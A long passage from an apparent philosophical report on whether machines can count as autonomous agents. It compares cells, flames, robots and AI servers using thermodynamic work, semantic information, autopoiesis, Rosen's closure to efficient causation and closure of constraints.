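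The entropy balance applies to a refrigerator, which keeps its inside cold by sending entropy into the kitchen, exactly as it applies to a cell. It therefore doesn't support Hossaini's editorial, which calls the second law the "bright line" between organisms and everything else, machines included, because life does not run down. Individual organisms do run down, since animals grow old and die. Life has lasted four billion years only as a line of descent. If the second law helps separate organisms from machines, the difference must lie in how each meets the need to export entropy.

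### Work and the things that channel it

In *Molecular autonomous agents*, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman (2003) began with a bacterium swimming towards glucose. People readily say that it is going to get food, yet it is only a physical system. Kauffman asked what a physical system must be like to act on its own behalf, and proposed that an autonomous agent is a system that can reproduce itself and perform at least one thermodynamic work cycle.

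A work cycle is what a heat engine does. Kauffman's example is the Carnot cycle, the textbook ideal of such an engine, in which a cylinder of gas moves between a hot body and a cold one:

1. Against the hot body, the gas expands and pushes a piston out.
2. Away from both bodies, it goes on expanding and cools.
3. Against the cold body, somebody pushes the piston part of the way back, and the gas gives off heat.
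4. Away from both again, a further push compresses the gas until it is as hot as it was at the start.

The cycle couples expansion, which happens by itself, to compression, which has to be driven. Kauffman adds a handle to the usual diagram because somebody has to move the cylinder at the right moments, a job done by gears and chains in a real engine. He thinks physics has good theories of matter, energy and entropy but none of this kind of organisation.

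Kauffman also sketched an imaginary chemical agent. A short strand of DNA joins two shorter strands into a copy of itself. The breakdown of pyrophosphate, a phosphate compound, drives the copying further than it would otherwise go. Light then supplies the energy to rebuild the pyrophosphate, so the cycle can repeat. Feedback takes the place of the engine's gears, with free phosphate speeding up the copying and pyrophosphate slowing its own production. When Kauffman wrote, chemists had already made self-copying molecules and molecular motors but had not yet combined them in one system.

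A steam engine performs work cycles all day, so under Kauffman's definition it is not an agent only because it does not reproduce. That seems the wrong reason. A mule does plenty of work and has no foals, but nobody would say that it can't act. In Edge's *The Adjacent Possible*, Kauffman says that his definition fits all free-living cells apart from "weird special cases", but counting the division of a mule's cells as reproduction would make the cells the agents, not the mule. Kauffman also says that definitions are useful or useless, not true or false, so his cannot show that machines can't act. He expected people to build autonomous agents within decades.

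His account of work is more helpful. He follows the chemist Peter Atkins, who defines work as the constrained release of energy into a few degrees of freedom, meaning a few of the many ways things could move. Gunpowder exploding in the open sends hot gas in every direction, but in a cannon the barrel confines the gas and the ball shoots out of the end. Kauffman and Roli (2024) use this example in *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* to show that there is no work without constraints. The cannon is a constraint, and somebody had to do work to make it.

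Kauffman and Roli's slogan for this is that there is no work without constraints and no constraints without work. Kauffman is more careful in the earlier paper, where he says that making constraints typically takes work but need not always, since some form when a system drops to a lower energy. Fatty molecules in water, for example, form a membrane by themselves, though the cell still has to do work to make the molecules.

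A cell does work to build constraints, and those constraints direct further work. For example, the cell links amino acids into an enzyme, and the enzyme speeds up one of several reactions that two molecules could undergo, which directs the energy they release. A product of that reaction may drift to the membrane and open a channel, letting in ions whose flow can drive further work. Kauffman calls this propagating work, and in a growing cell it continues until there is a second cell. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) points out that a cell, unlike ordinary machinery, makes or alters most of its constraints as it works.

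Engines have fixed constraints. Petrol burns in a car's cylinders, the pistons move and the wheels turn, but none of this work makes a cylinder. As Kauffman and Roli put it, computers and locomotives do not construct themselves. *Revisiting the Gaia Hypothesis* (2011), in its account of Kauffman, treats work on the constraints that make work possible as a defining feature of autonomous agents. This is a better criterion than reproduction because it excludes the steam engine but still includes the mule, which is usually sterile.

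### Hossaini's version

Hossaini combined two of Kauffman's definitions to define an autonomous agent as an autocatalytic system that can reproduce and can capture energy for its metabolism, which consists of one or more work cycles. He uses this definition to separate biological agency from mechanical agency, because organisms keep themselves going with energy from their surroundings.

The word "autocatalytic" is ambiguous here. In chemistry, a reaction is autocatalytic when one of its products speeds it up, as when the DNA strand in Kauffman's sketch helps to make more copies of itself. Hossaini uses "autocatalyze" at one point for a machine that makes its own replacements. Elsewhere he glosses "autocatalytic" as self-fuelling, and in the proposals for regulation at the end of his article, he uses "autocatalyze" to mean seeking energy directly from the environment.

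A machine can capture its own energy without making its own parts, as a solar garden lamp does. A factory that made all its own spare parts could still run on electricity from the grid. If capturing energy were enough for biological agency, the lamp would have it, which Hossaini is unlikely to have intended. His definition is more plausible if the system must use the energy to make and repair itself, but that condition concerns how a system uses energy rather than where it gets it.

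### Watts per kilogram

Perhaps agents simply use more energy than other things. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson has ranked the complexity of systems, from galaxies to human societies, by the power flowing through each kilogram. We can use the same measure to compare a cell with a computer or the Sun.

| System | Power (watts) | Mass (kilograms) | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.0 × 10³⁰ | 0.0002 |
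| Solar-powered Mars rover | 37 | 185 | 0.2 |
| Person sitting still | 100 | 70 | 1.4 |
| AI server at full load | 10,200 | 130 | 78 |
| Bacterium dividing every hour | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹⁵ | about 200 |
| Candle flame | 70 | less than 10⁻⁶ | more than 50 million |

The rover's figure is for NASA's Opportunity with new solar panels, averaged over a Martian day. The server is Nvidia's DGX H100 from 2022, which holds eight AI chips. Its power and weight are Nvidia's specifications, and the weight includes the case and fans. The bacterium's figure is a rough estimate. Building one *E. coli* takes roughly ten billion molecules of ATP, the cell's energy carrier, and each releases about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

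The Sun comes last because its mass is so large that its output per kilogram is small. The server's rate is more than fifty times the person's and several times that of the human brain, which uses about 20 watts and weighs about 1.4 kilograms. If the rate of throughput made something an agent, an AI server would be a much stronger candidate than a person, and a candle flame would be a stronger candidate than either. The rate also varies greatly within a single organism. When a bacterium runs out of food, its rate falls to a small fraction of what it was during growth.

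The server's figure depends on what we include in its mass. It falls sharply if we add the building, the cooling plant and a share of a power station. This dependence on where we draw the boundary makes the criterion even less useful for deciding what acts.

A high rate of energy use may also count against agency. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, says that dissipative systems, from candle flames to organisms, use up differences in free energy as fast as they can. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that this makes a mere dissipative structure self-eliminating, because it consumes the conditions of its own persistence, whereas an agent works to preserve itself. But consuming one's own supplies doesn't clearly separate hurricanes from agents. A hurricane cools the sea that supplies its energy, and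 bacteria in a flask of sugar solution multiply until they have eaten the sugar, after which most of them starve.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) note in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* that there need be no clear relation between how much energy flows through a system and how well it maintains itself.

### What the energy pays for

Jaeger distinguishes organisms from flames by what their energy does. Organisms use the work they get from it to build constraints, which direct the flow of energy and matter so that the process continues. We can test this by asking what share of a system's work goes into building and repairing the parts that capture its energy.

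A growing bacterium spends a large share of its energy on making the parts that capture energy. Making protein uses more energy than anything else it does, and many of the proteins are the enzymes and membrane pumps that extract energy from food. An exact percentage would depend on whether one counts parts such as ribosomes, which take in no sugar themselves but make the enzymes that do. When the bacterium stops growing, much of the energy it still uses goes to upkeep, such as replacing damaged proteins and pumping ions back across the membrane.

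The Opportunity rover collected all its own energy and spent none of it on making or mending solar panels. It used the energy for driving, instruments, radio and heaters. The heaters were a kind of self-maintenance, because they protected the rover's electronics from damage by the cold. But Opportunity could not clean its panels and depended on the wind to blow the dust off. In June 2018, a dust storm cut its daily supply from several hundred watt-hours to about 22, and NASA received no further signals from it.

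A robot vacuum uses its energy for suction, brushes and wheels, and none of it for making a battery. If it cleans for 90 minutes and takes a minute to drive back to its dock, it spends about 1 per cent of its running time getting more energy.

A data centre comes a little closer to maintaining itself. Cooling and losses in the power supply take about a third of the electricity at an ordinary site and less than a tenth at the most efficient ones, and the chips would soon overheat without cooling. Engineers also use data centres to design new chips, so some of the computing contributes to later versions of the hardware. But people in factories elsewhere make the chips, and technicians install them. If we enlarged the system to include the factories, the power stations and the staff, it would build and repair its own parts, but it would also contain thousands of people and so be a poor example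 of a machine that maintains itself.

This test separates the bacterium from all three machines, which the rate of throughput could not do. But agency can't depend on the size of the share. A marathon runner spends most of her energy on moving her legs and a smaller share on repair than when she is asleep, yet she is no less an agent while she runs. Both the bacterium and the runner do their own necessary upkeep, whether it takes most of their energy or only a little.

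### The dormant spore

Some bacteria can almost stop using energy. When food runs short, *Bacillus subtilis* forms a tough, dry spore with metabolism so low that it is hard to detect. The spore can survive for years, and in thermodynamic terms it resembles a rock. It lasts because very little happens inside it, not because it repairs itself, so damage to its DNA accumulates. When suitable nutrients appear, the spore can germinate within minutes, and the cell then repairs the damage and starts to grow.

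If an agent must be doing work on its own upkeep at every moment, a dormant spore is not an agent, and a bacterium can stop being one and start again years later. That isn't absurd, since a dormant spore does very little that anyone would call acting. Alternatively, one could say the spore remains an agent because it still has the capacity for that work, as Aristotle's builder keeps the art of building while asleep.

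Appealing to capacity raises a problem, though, because a robot vacuum in its box also has the capacity to do everything it does when someone charges it. The two capacities must differ in what they are for. A germinating spore makes new enzymes and membrane from food, which let it capture more food, whereas a vacuum that starts up cleans the floor. A virus particle is as inert as the spore, but it can do nothing without a host. The spore can therefore be classed with the other bacteria, but only if the test is what a system's organisation does over its life cycle and not how much energy it is using today.

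### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert offer a way to measure the information that helps to keep a system in existence, which they call semantic information. This is closely related to how the system uses its energy. Most self-maintaining systems need information to find energy and avoid harm, but a system can also carry a great deal of information that makes no difference to its survival, which their measure leaves out.

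They begin by dividing the world into a system, *X*, and its environment, *Y*, and by choosing a length of time, τ. At the start, the states of the two may correlate. A bird that has hidden food, for instance, has a memory that matches the places where the food is. The strength of the correlation is the mutual information, in bits:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *S*(*X*) + *S*(*Y*) − *S*(*X*,*Y*)

where *S* is Shannon's measure of uncertainty, which the report earlier wrote as *H*. If the memory and the hiding places had nothing to do with each other, *I* would be zero.

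Next they define the system's viability, a measure of how far it still exists at the end, as the negative of its entropy at time τ, *V* = −*S*(*X*τ). They use entropy because far fewer arrangements of the same atoms make a working organism than a heap. They cite an estimate that only one in about 2⁴⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* is a living *E. coli*. A system with high entropy is therefore very unlikely to be in an arrangement that works.

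Then comes the scrambling. They keep the same range of systems and the same range of environments but pair them at random, let everything run under the same laws until τ, and measure the viability again. The value of the information is the amount by which viability falls:

Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled)

The fall is close to zero for rocks, since a rock moved to another field crumbles no faster. It is also small for hurricanes. A hurricane in the Caribbean needs a warm sea and cool air above it, but over the next hour it would survive about as well over any other patch of warm sea. The fall is much larger for birds that have stored food, because a bird moved to an unfamiliar forest can't find its stores and may die within the year. This measure improves on counting energy, because a hurricane scores low despite its huge energy throughput.

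The paper's worked example is a simulated creature looking for food, which is easy to change into a robot looking for its charger. The robot is in a corridor with five sections, and the charger is equally likely to be in any of them. The robot starts in the middle section with the charger's position in its memory. It drives towards the remembered position and can dock if it comes within one section of the charger, but it never searches.

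The memory holds log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information. If the charger is in one of the three middle sections, the robot can dock at once, so the memory only needs to record whether the charger is at the left end, at the right end or in between. These possibilities have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, which gives about 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits could be scrambled without harm, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert would count only the 1.37 bits as semantic information.

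Scrambling the whole memory makes the robot run flat in 24 per cent of cases, compared with none when its memory is right. The charger is at one of the ends in 40 per cent of cases, and in 60 per cent of those a robot with a random memory fails to get near it (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24). A robot that follows an infrared signal to its dock doesn't need to know the position in advance. For such cases, the paper has a second version of the measure, which keeps the starting point the same and scrambles what the system picks up from its surroundings at each step.

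Information can also do harm. In another simulation, the creature moves away from where it expects the food to be, and scrambling its information makes it live longer, so the information has negative value. When information helps, the energy gained can far exceed the energy needed to acquire it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules in one of two places, when there is time to visit only one. Knowing which place to visit yields an extra half a million joules on average, while acquiring one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

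### What counts as survival for a robot?

So far the robot seems to use information to keep going, much as the bird does, but this depends on how we define viability. In the simulation, scrambling lowers the creature's viability by 22.1 bits, a figure that depends on stipulating that being dead has an entropy of 100 bits. This is a fair simplification for an animal, since a dead bird decays. But when a robot's battery goes flat, its motors, wheels and memory stay as orderly as before, and its owner can recharge it later.

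Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss other definitions of viability, and for the robot they give very different results.

| Definition of viability | What happens when the robot runs flat | Value of knowing where the charger is |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | The robot stays in one piece | Close to nothing |
| Distance from equilibrium, or how much work one could extract | The robot loses the energy in its battery | Large |
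| Chance of being in a chosen set of states, such as "charged" | The robot leaves the set | 24 percentage points |

Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the definition of viability. They reply that viability is nevertheless less arbitrary than an assigned goal, because it applies to any physical system and because almost any goal requires the system to survive. They also think it may be possible to derive viability from how the system and its environment behave. The choice of definition hardly matters for the bird, because a bird that can't find food loses its energy, leaves the set of living states and falls apart, which is a loss of viability under every definition. The definitions give different results for the robot because running out of energy doesn't destroy it. We can call running flat a failure, but the obvious reason for doing so is that the robot's owner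 wanted a clean floor.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information, and they allow that robots could qualify. Their measure depends on whether a system's information helps it to last, not on who builds or repairs the system. If an operator shuts down language-model agents that do poor work and keeps the useful ones running, scrambling what an agent knows about a user's files will shorten its life. That knowledge therefore counts, oddly, as semantic information, even though it has no direct effect on whether the agent's server keeps running. A farmer may likewise feed a sheepdog because it is good with sheep, but the dog digests the food and rebuilds its own muscles with it.

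## Self-maintenance defined exactly

A sheepdog maintains itself, while a robot vacuum hardly does. But if self-maintenance is any activity by which a system helps to sustain the conditions for its own existence, a candle flame also maintains itself. Since the 1950s, biologists and philosophers have proposed several stricter definitions, which do not all exclude machines for the same reason.

### A flame and a bacterium

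The philosopher Mark Bickhard defined a self-maintaining system as one that contributes to the conditions it needs in order to continue, as Vernon, Lowe and colleagues (2015) report in *Embodied cognition and circular causality*. His example of the simplest kind is a candle flame. The flame's heat melts wax, which climbs the wick and turns into the vapour that burns. Hot air rises from the flame and draws in fresh air from below, which brings oxygen and carries off the waste gases. The flame also keeps itself hot enough to go on burning.

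The flame can maintain itself in only one way, and it can't look for more wax when the supply runs low. The bacterium *E. coli* keeps swimming in the same direction while the sugar around it gets more concentrated, but tumbles and sets off in a new direction when the concentration falls. Bickhard called this *recursive* self-maintenance because the system switches between ways of keeping itself going as conditions change.

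A robot vacuum can also switch. If it can't detect the infrared signal from its dock, it may follow the walls until it does. To exclude the robot, we have to consider what the switching keeps going. A flame that stops burning no longer exists, but a flat battery, as we saw, doesn't destroy the robot. Vernon and colleagues distinguish behavioural autonomy, roughly how well a system copes without help and sets its own goals, from constitutive autonomy, which concerns the internal processes that keep the system in existence. The vacuum has a little of the behavioural kind. The stricter definitions are attempts to state exactly what the constitutive kind involves.

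### Autopoiesis

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are *autopoietic*, or self-producing. Under Varela's definition, quoted in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* (Rennard, 2004), an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. These components continually regenerate the network and give the system a boundary that makes it a distinct unit in space. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions make fatty molecules called lipids, which form a membrane that keeps the reacting chemicals together.

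This definition excludes the vacuum, which makes none of its own parts. Rennard objects that it still includes convection cells, which are lifeless. That seems wrong, since a convection cell in water only arranges the water already there and doesn't produce any. His other objection is harder to answer. A system either is autopoietic or isn't, but life presumably arose by degrees, so some systems ought to have been partly alive.

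Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, have a different complaint, that Maturana and Varela held that a cell is open to matter and energy but closed in its organisation without explaining precisely what closes or how the closure relates to the openness. "Closure" could then mean any circle of causes, and these are common in nature. In the water cycle, for example, water evaporates from the sea, falls as rain and runs back. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) counts the water cycle, candles and tornadoes as closed in this loose sense, because each process in them helps to bring about another.

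The first computer model of autopoiesis, or self-production, had a related gap. According to Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, it relied on catalysts supplied from outside, so it left out how a self-producing system makes its own catalysts.

### Rosen's closed loop

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had been working on that problem since the 1950s. Suppose a cell turns nutrients, *A*, into a network of chemical products, *B*, with the help of enzymes, *f*. Rosen wrote this as a function:

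*B* = *f*(*A*)

If someone asks why *B* is there, we can mention *A*, the material that went in, or *f*, which did the converting. Rosen borrowed Aristotle's terms and called *A* the material cause and *f* the efficient cause. So far a bakery would fit as well as a cell. But enzymes decay, so something in the cell must keep making *f*. Rosen called this function repair and wrote it as Φ:

*f* = Φ(*B*)

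Now something has to make Φ, and something else has to make whatever makes Φ, apparently without end. Rosen stopped the regress by giving the job to *B*, which the system already produces:

Φ = *B*(*f*)

Every efficient cause in the system now comes from within it. Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation" and held that a material system is an organism if and only if it is closed in this way.

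Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, regard it as uncontroversial that an organism must make its own catalysts. The equations are difficult to apply to a real cell because it is hard to say which molecules *B* stands for when it acts on *f* to produce Φ. Montévil and Mossio think Rosen was right about what closes but too abstract about how to find it, and they replace his efficient causes with constraints.

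### Closure of constraints

The report has already used "constraint" for things like the barrel of a cannon. Montévil and Mossio give it an exact definition. Take a process in which *A* becomes *B*, and a length of time τ that suits that process. A thing *C* is a constraint on the process if two conditions hold:

- *A* becomes *B* differently under the influence of *C* than it would without it.
- The features of *C* that make this difference stay the same through the process, over the time τ.

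Enzymes meet both conditions. An enzyme can make a reaction that might otherwise take centuries happen in a fraction of a second, and the enzyme is unchanged afterward. It changes briefly while it holds the reacting molecule, and it breaks down over hours or days, so it is a constraint only on the timescale of the reaction. Blood vessels are constraints on the flow of oxygen for the same reason, though they too change over months and years.

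Constraints channel energy but don't provide it. Montévil and Mossio argue that this is true even of the heart, which pushes the blood along. They say the energy comes from chemical fuel in the heart muscle, which the heartbeat uses up, while the constraint is the heart's architecture, which is much the same after the beat as before.

Constraints wear out, so something has to renew them. One constraint *depends* on another when the second constrains a process that produces features the first needs to do its work. An enzyme depends on the ribosomes that build it and on the messenger RNA that specifies the order of its amino acids. Making the enzyme uses up amino acids and energy, but not the ribosomes or the RNA.

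A set of constraints is closed when each one depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it. As Corti points out, closure applies only to constraints, and matter and energy still pass through the system. For example, a bacterium doesn't have to make its own sugar.

The candle flame fits this definition poorly. The wick is a constraint because it channels melted wax to the flame, but the flame does not make the wick and slowly burns it. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) accordingly treats closure as the step from a flame to a cell. In *What makes biological organisation teleological?* (2017), Mossio and Bich more cautiously say it remains controversial whether flames and other dissipative structures have some simpler form of self-determination.

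### A cell and a server

The definition is easiest to apply by asking, for each part of a system, what makes or renews it.

| Part | What it channels | What makes or renews it | Inside the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cell** | | | |
| Lipid-making enzyme | Reactions that build lipids | Ribosomes, from amino acids that transporters let in | Yes |
| Membrane | Movement of molecules in and out | Lipid-making enzymes | Yes |
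| Transporter | Entry of amino acids | Ribosomes, and the membrane in which it folds into shape | Yes |
| **Server** | | | |
| Processor | Electric currents, so that they carry out instructions | A chip factory, and a technician who fits the new one | No |
| Power supply | Conversion of mains current to a low, steady voltage | A factory and a technician | No |
| Cooling | Flow of heat away from the chips | A factory and a technician | No |
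| Control software | Fan speeds and the order of tasks | Programmers write it, and the processor refreshes the copy in memory | Partly |

In the cell, we can draw an arrow from each part to a part that it helps to produce. The enzyme makes lipids for the membrane. The membrane's oily interior helps the transporter fold into its working shape. The transporter lets in amino acids, which ribosomes use to build more of the enzyme, so the arrows form a loop. For the last arrow, we treat the whole route from amino acids outside the cell to a finished enzyme as one process, which the transporter and the ribosomes both constrain. The ribosomes belong to a larger loop of the same kind, because the cell makes them too.

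The server's parts also depend on one another, but mostly for how they operate, not for how they come to exist. The power supply powers the processor and the fans, and the software sets the fans' speed. A new processor, fan or power supply has to come from outside the server.

The software is less clear-cut. While running, it is stored in memory chips as a pattern of electric charges, which leak away so fast that the hardware typically has to rewrite them every 64 milliseconds. The memory controller that triggers this rewriting is usually part of the processor, so the running software depends on the processor to keep existing. The software in turn protects the processor from overheating by keeping the fans running. If protecting a part counted as renewing it, the software and the processor would form a closed set of two.

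Montévil and Mossio's definition seems to rule this out, because it requires one constraint to help produce the other, and cooling a chip only slows its wear. Still, the definition looks fragile, because only the verb "produce" excludes a server. Critics have accused the whole approach of including too much. Rider replies in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model* that they misunderstand the theory's purpose, since it is a general model that deliberately leaves out detail.

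A system can maintain itself even if some arrows lead out of it. Human beings can't make thiamine (vitamin B1), which the body turns into a helper molecule that several of its enzymes need. The helper molecule speeds up reactions without being used up, so it is part of a constraint, and an arrow from it leads out of the body to a plant or a microbe. Read strictly, Rosen's condition that *every* efficient cause must come from within would exclude people. Montévil and Mossio's condition does not, because a constraint in a closed set may also depend on things outside the set. A person and the server are better compared by what remains when we ignore the outside arrows. In a person, thousands of constraints still produce one another, while in the server at most a piece of software and a chip preserve each other.

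Mossio and Bich think closure is highly unlikely to occur outside biology, though they allow that it might occur in ecosystems. Their judgement is about what exists now and what seems feasible. The definition does not require carbon or cells, so a machine that made and replaced enough of its own parts would satisfy it.

### Precariousness

A system is precarious when its parts decay unless its own activity renews them. Many who connect agency with self-maintenance think that precariousness is essential. Under ordinary conditions, the enzymes in a dead cell stop working within a year, whereas a processor can spend a year in a drawer and then work as well as before.

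Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, compares a living cell with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid. The centre monitors millions of sensors and calls up reserves when demand rises, for example by having water released from a mountain reservoir in Wales. It runs on electricity itself, so if it let the grid fail, it would stop working once its backup generators ran out. In that sense its activity sustains itself, as in the water cycle. But its transistors and copper wires stay intact during a blackout and work again when the power returns. Nave argues that a cell depends on its activity for its existence as well, because its enzymes and membrane disintegrate without the metabolism that they make possible.

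A part that merely persists does not count towards self-maintenance. If it would last just as well with the rest of the system switched off, the system isn't doing anything to keep it. Montévil and Mossio give a ramp as an example of a constraint of this kind. It guides a ball that rolls down it, but the rolling does not produce or preserve the ramp.

The contrast between cells and machines is less sharp than Nave suggests. Laboratories keep bacteria in freezers for decades and then revive them, and spores can stay dormant for similarly long periods without being frozen. Tooth enamel lasts for most of a lifetime, although the cells that made it die before the tooth comes through the gum. Processors also wear out, because currents shift atoms in their wiring. Everything decays at some rate, so precariousness is a matter of degree that depends on temperature and time.

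A cell differs from other fragile things in that it replaces most of its parts about as fast as they decay. Fragility alone does not make a system self-maintaining. A snowman is extremely precarious but does nothing to preserve itself, and the charges in a memory chip decay far faster than any enzyme. Precariousness still matters, because a system that did not decay would not need to maintain itself.

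### Feedback and recursion

People often confuse closure with two other kinds of loop that are common in machines. The first is feedback. In a heating system, the room temperature controls the thermostat, the thermostat controls the boiler, and the boiler changes the room temperature. But the thermostat does not make the boiler, and both remain intact if someone cuts the wire between them.

The other is recursion, in which a procedure refers to itself. To find the factorial of 5, a program multiplies 5 by the factorial of 4, for which it needs the factorial of 3, and so on down to 1. The circularity is in the instructions, not in the processor that carries them out.

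Rubin and colleagues trace how closure became mixed up with these. The founders of cybernetics in the 1940s wanted to explain purposes by circular causes, and they took as their model feedback, which engineers already understood from the governors of steam engines. Von Foerster later called this "thermostat cybernetics" and said that it had never much interested him. Later writers kept the idea of circularity but applied closure to different things. Ashby applied it to information, describing some systems as "open to energy but closed to information and control". Maturana applied it to operations, and Kauffman applied it to catalysis, in a chemical mixture where every molecule is either food from outside or the product of a reaction that another molecule in the mixture speeds up.

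Language-model agents have more loops than most software. Besides the loop of actions and results, Rubin and colleagues mention stored memories, which influence later conversations, and training on human ratings, which gives a model lasting tendencies. But they argue that only information and changes of state go round these loops, and that none of the loops regenerates the structures that make it possible. That seems right for present systems, since an agent that rewrites its notes does not renew the hardware it runs on.

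One of their biological examples is less convincing. They present enzyme folding as a model case of closure because a cell needs folded enzymes and, they say, enzymes can't fold without the cell. Many proteins do need help folding, but around 1960 the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded enzyme, ribonuclease, could refold and work again in a test tube. Building an enzyme's chain of amino acids is a better example, because in nature that requires ribosomes, which cells make.

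### Can a computer simulate closure?

Rosen concluded from his definition that no computer could simulate a system closed to efficient causation. He argued that a simulation has to split the system into separable states, and that trying to build the closed loop from those states leads back to the endless regress, so the computation would never finish.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, replied by writing the loop as a program. They used the lambda calculus, a notation from the 1930s in which any function can take any other function as its input, or even itself. If *fA* means "*f* applied to *A*", Rosen's three equations become:

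*fA* = *B*

Φ*B* = *f*

*Bf* = Φ

Substituting for *B* and Φ in the middle equation leaves only *f* and *A*:

*f* = ((*fA*)*f*)(*fA*)

The lambda calculus can solve this equation with a standard tool, the fixed-point operator *Y*, even though having *f* on both sides looks like the regress again. For any function *M*, *Y* gives a term *YM* that *M* leaves unchanged, so *YM* = *M*(*YM*). Let *G* be the function that turns any *x* into ((*xA*)*x*)(*xA*). Then *f* = *YG* solves the equation, and *B* and Φ follow from it. Mossio and colleagues describe the result as a program that writes a second program, which writes a third, which writes the first.

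An even simpler solution is to let *f*, *B* and Φ all be a function that ignores its input and returns itself. Every application then gives the same function, so all three equations hold. The function takes two lines of Python, and each call finishes at once. This leaves little doubt that a computer can satisfy the equations, but it also suggests that they are very weak conditions, since this function is clearly not a model of a cell.

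Rubin and colleagues side with Rosen. They object that the 2009 paper counts a computation that never stops as computable, and they argue that closure would be uncomputable if every computation had to stop. They cite Alan Turing's halting problem result, that no single method can determine for every program whether it will stop. But that result doesn't prevent us from knowing what a particular program does, and useful programs such as operating systems are designed to run indefinitely. A simulated cell could also run indefinitely, one computable step at a time. Their other objection, that the three equations misrepresent Rosen's original scheme, is more promising. They call their conclusions provisional.

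Some of Rosen's defenders argue instead that his loop is impredicative, meaning that it defines a thing in terms of a collection that includes it. Mossio and colleagues answer that the loop is circular but not impredicative, and that some impredicative systems are computable anyway. Korbak (2023), in *Self-organisation, (M, R)–systems and enactive cognitive science*, adds that Rosen's argument assumes a model of a living thing can ignore time and material. Korbak thinks enactivists, who hold that minds depend on the bodily activity of living things, can't accept this assumption, though they sometimes rely on Rosen's argument.

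The dispute has limited bearing on machines, because Mossio and colleagues agree with Rosen that no computer's operation produces the device that reads and carries out its instructions. In a simulation, enzymes become data, and the processor carries out every operation. A server running a perfect simulation of a closed system would still get its chips from a factory. Whether the simulated system could count as maintaining itself is a separate question, which comes up again with the argument about machines. Even if Rosen is right about computation, that would not rule out a machine that physically built its own parts.

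### Removing relations one at a time

Rennard complained that autopoiesis is all or nothing. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) offers a graded alternative. It starts with the (F, A)-system, a model of the cell by the biochemist Jannie Hofmeyr. *F* stands for fabrication, such as linking amino acids into a chain, and *A* for assembly, such as folding the chain into a working enzyme. The paper adds relations for sensing the surroundings and responding to them. Deleting relations from the complete diagram then gives weaker and weaker organisations, down to simple networks of chemical reactions.

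One organisation ranks above another if it has all the other's relations and at least one more. This order is partial, because some pairs can't be ranked. A mature human red blood cell, for example, has a membrane and pumps ions across it, but it has lost its ribosomes and can't make new enzymes. Biologists can also break open bacteria and use the contents to make proteins, including enzymes, in a test tube for some hours, but this mixture has no membrane around it. The cell and the mixture each have a relation that the other lacks, so neither ranks above the other. López-Díaz and Gershenson stress that the order records which relations are present and does not imply that evolution progressed from lower to higher organisations.

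The diagrams also include time, since constraints act, decay and get replaced at different speeds. A red blood cell, for example, seems to maintain itself as well as any other cell over an hour, but not over four months, because its enzymes wear out and the body has to replace the whole cell with a new one from the bone marrow. A server can likewise run for months before anyone has to intervene, so a claim that a machine maintains itself means little unless it specifies a period.

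López-Díaz and Gershenson call the internal renewal of constraints autonomy. They think an agent must also adjust how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen, so they do not count even full closure as agency.

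## From self-maintenance to agency

A bacterium can maintain itself without doing much that looks like acting. In a warm, sugary broth, it takes in sugar, expels waste and replaces its worn enzymes whether or not it swims. Changing the surroundings is not enough for agency either. In *Organisms as Agents of Evolution*, the science writer Philip Ball (2023) gives the examples of the Sun, which warms the planets, and a cyclone, which wreaks destruction. He adopts the philosopher Alvaro Moreno's idea that an agent changes its surroundings in order to maintain itself.

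The difficulty is in the words "in order to". A candle flame melts wax, and the melted wax keeps it burning, but hardly anyone would say that the flame melts the wax in order to burn. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, tried to state what the flame lacks. Soto and Sonnenschein took their definition of an agent from this paper, which breaks it down into three conditions:

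- **Individuality:** the system itself draws the line between itself and its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** the system regulates what happens by a norm of its own, which it can fail to meet.

Barandiaran and his co-authors hold that a system is an agent, in a minimal sense, if and only if it is an individual, it is the source of its interaction with its environment, and that interaction can satisfy or violate a norm of its own. A kitten keeping warm against its mother meets only two of these conditions. It is an individual because it maintains itself, and the warmth satisfies a norm of its own because a kitten that gets too cold will die. But the kitten is not the source of the interaction, because its mother does the warming.

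### Who draws the boundary

A desk, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a workplace only because somebody finds it useful to group them. A clock holds together better because its parts interlock, but Barandiaran and colleagues think that what belongs to it as a clock still depends on a person who wants to know the time. They think people usually call robots agents on similarly weak grounds, because the parts move as one piece and the whole does something a designer finds useful. A cell makes its own membrane, so nobody has to mark it off from its surroundings.

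They support this condition with a regress argument. If every agent needed an observer to distinguish it from its surroundings, the observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on. This shows that some agents must define themselves, but not that all must. If people define themselves, the series can stop with people, and a robot could be an agent whose boundary people drew. To exclude the robot, one would have to show that a system can't have norms of its own if others drew its boundary.

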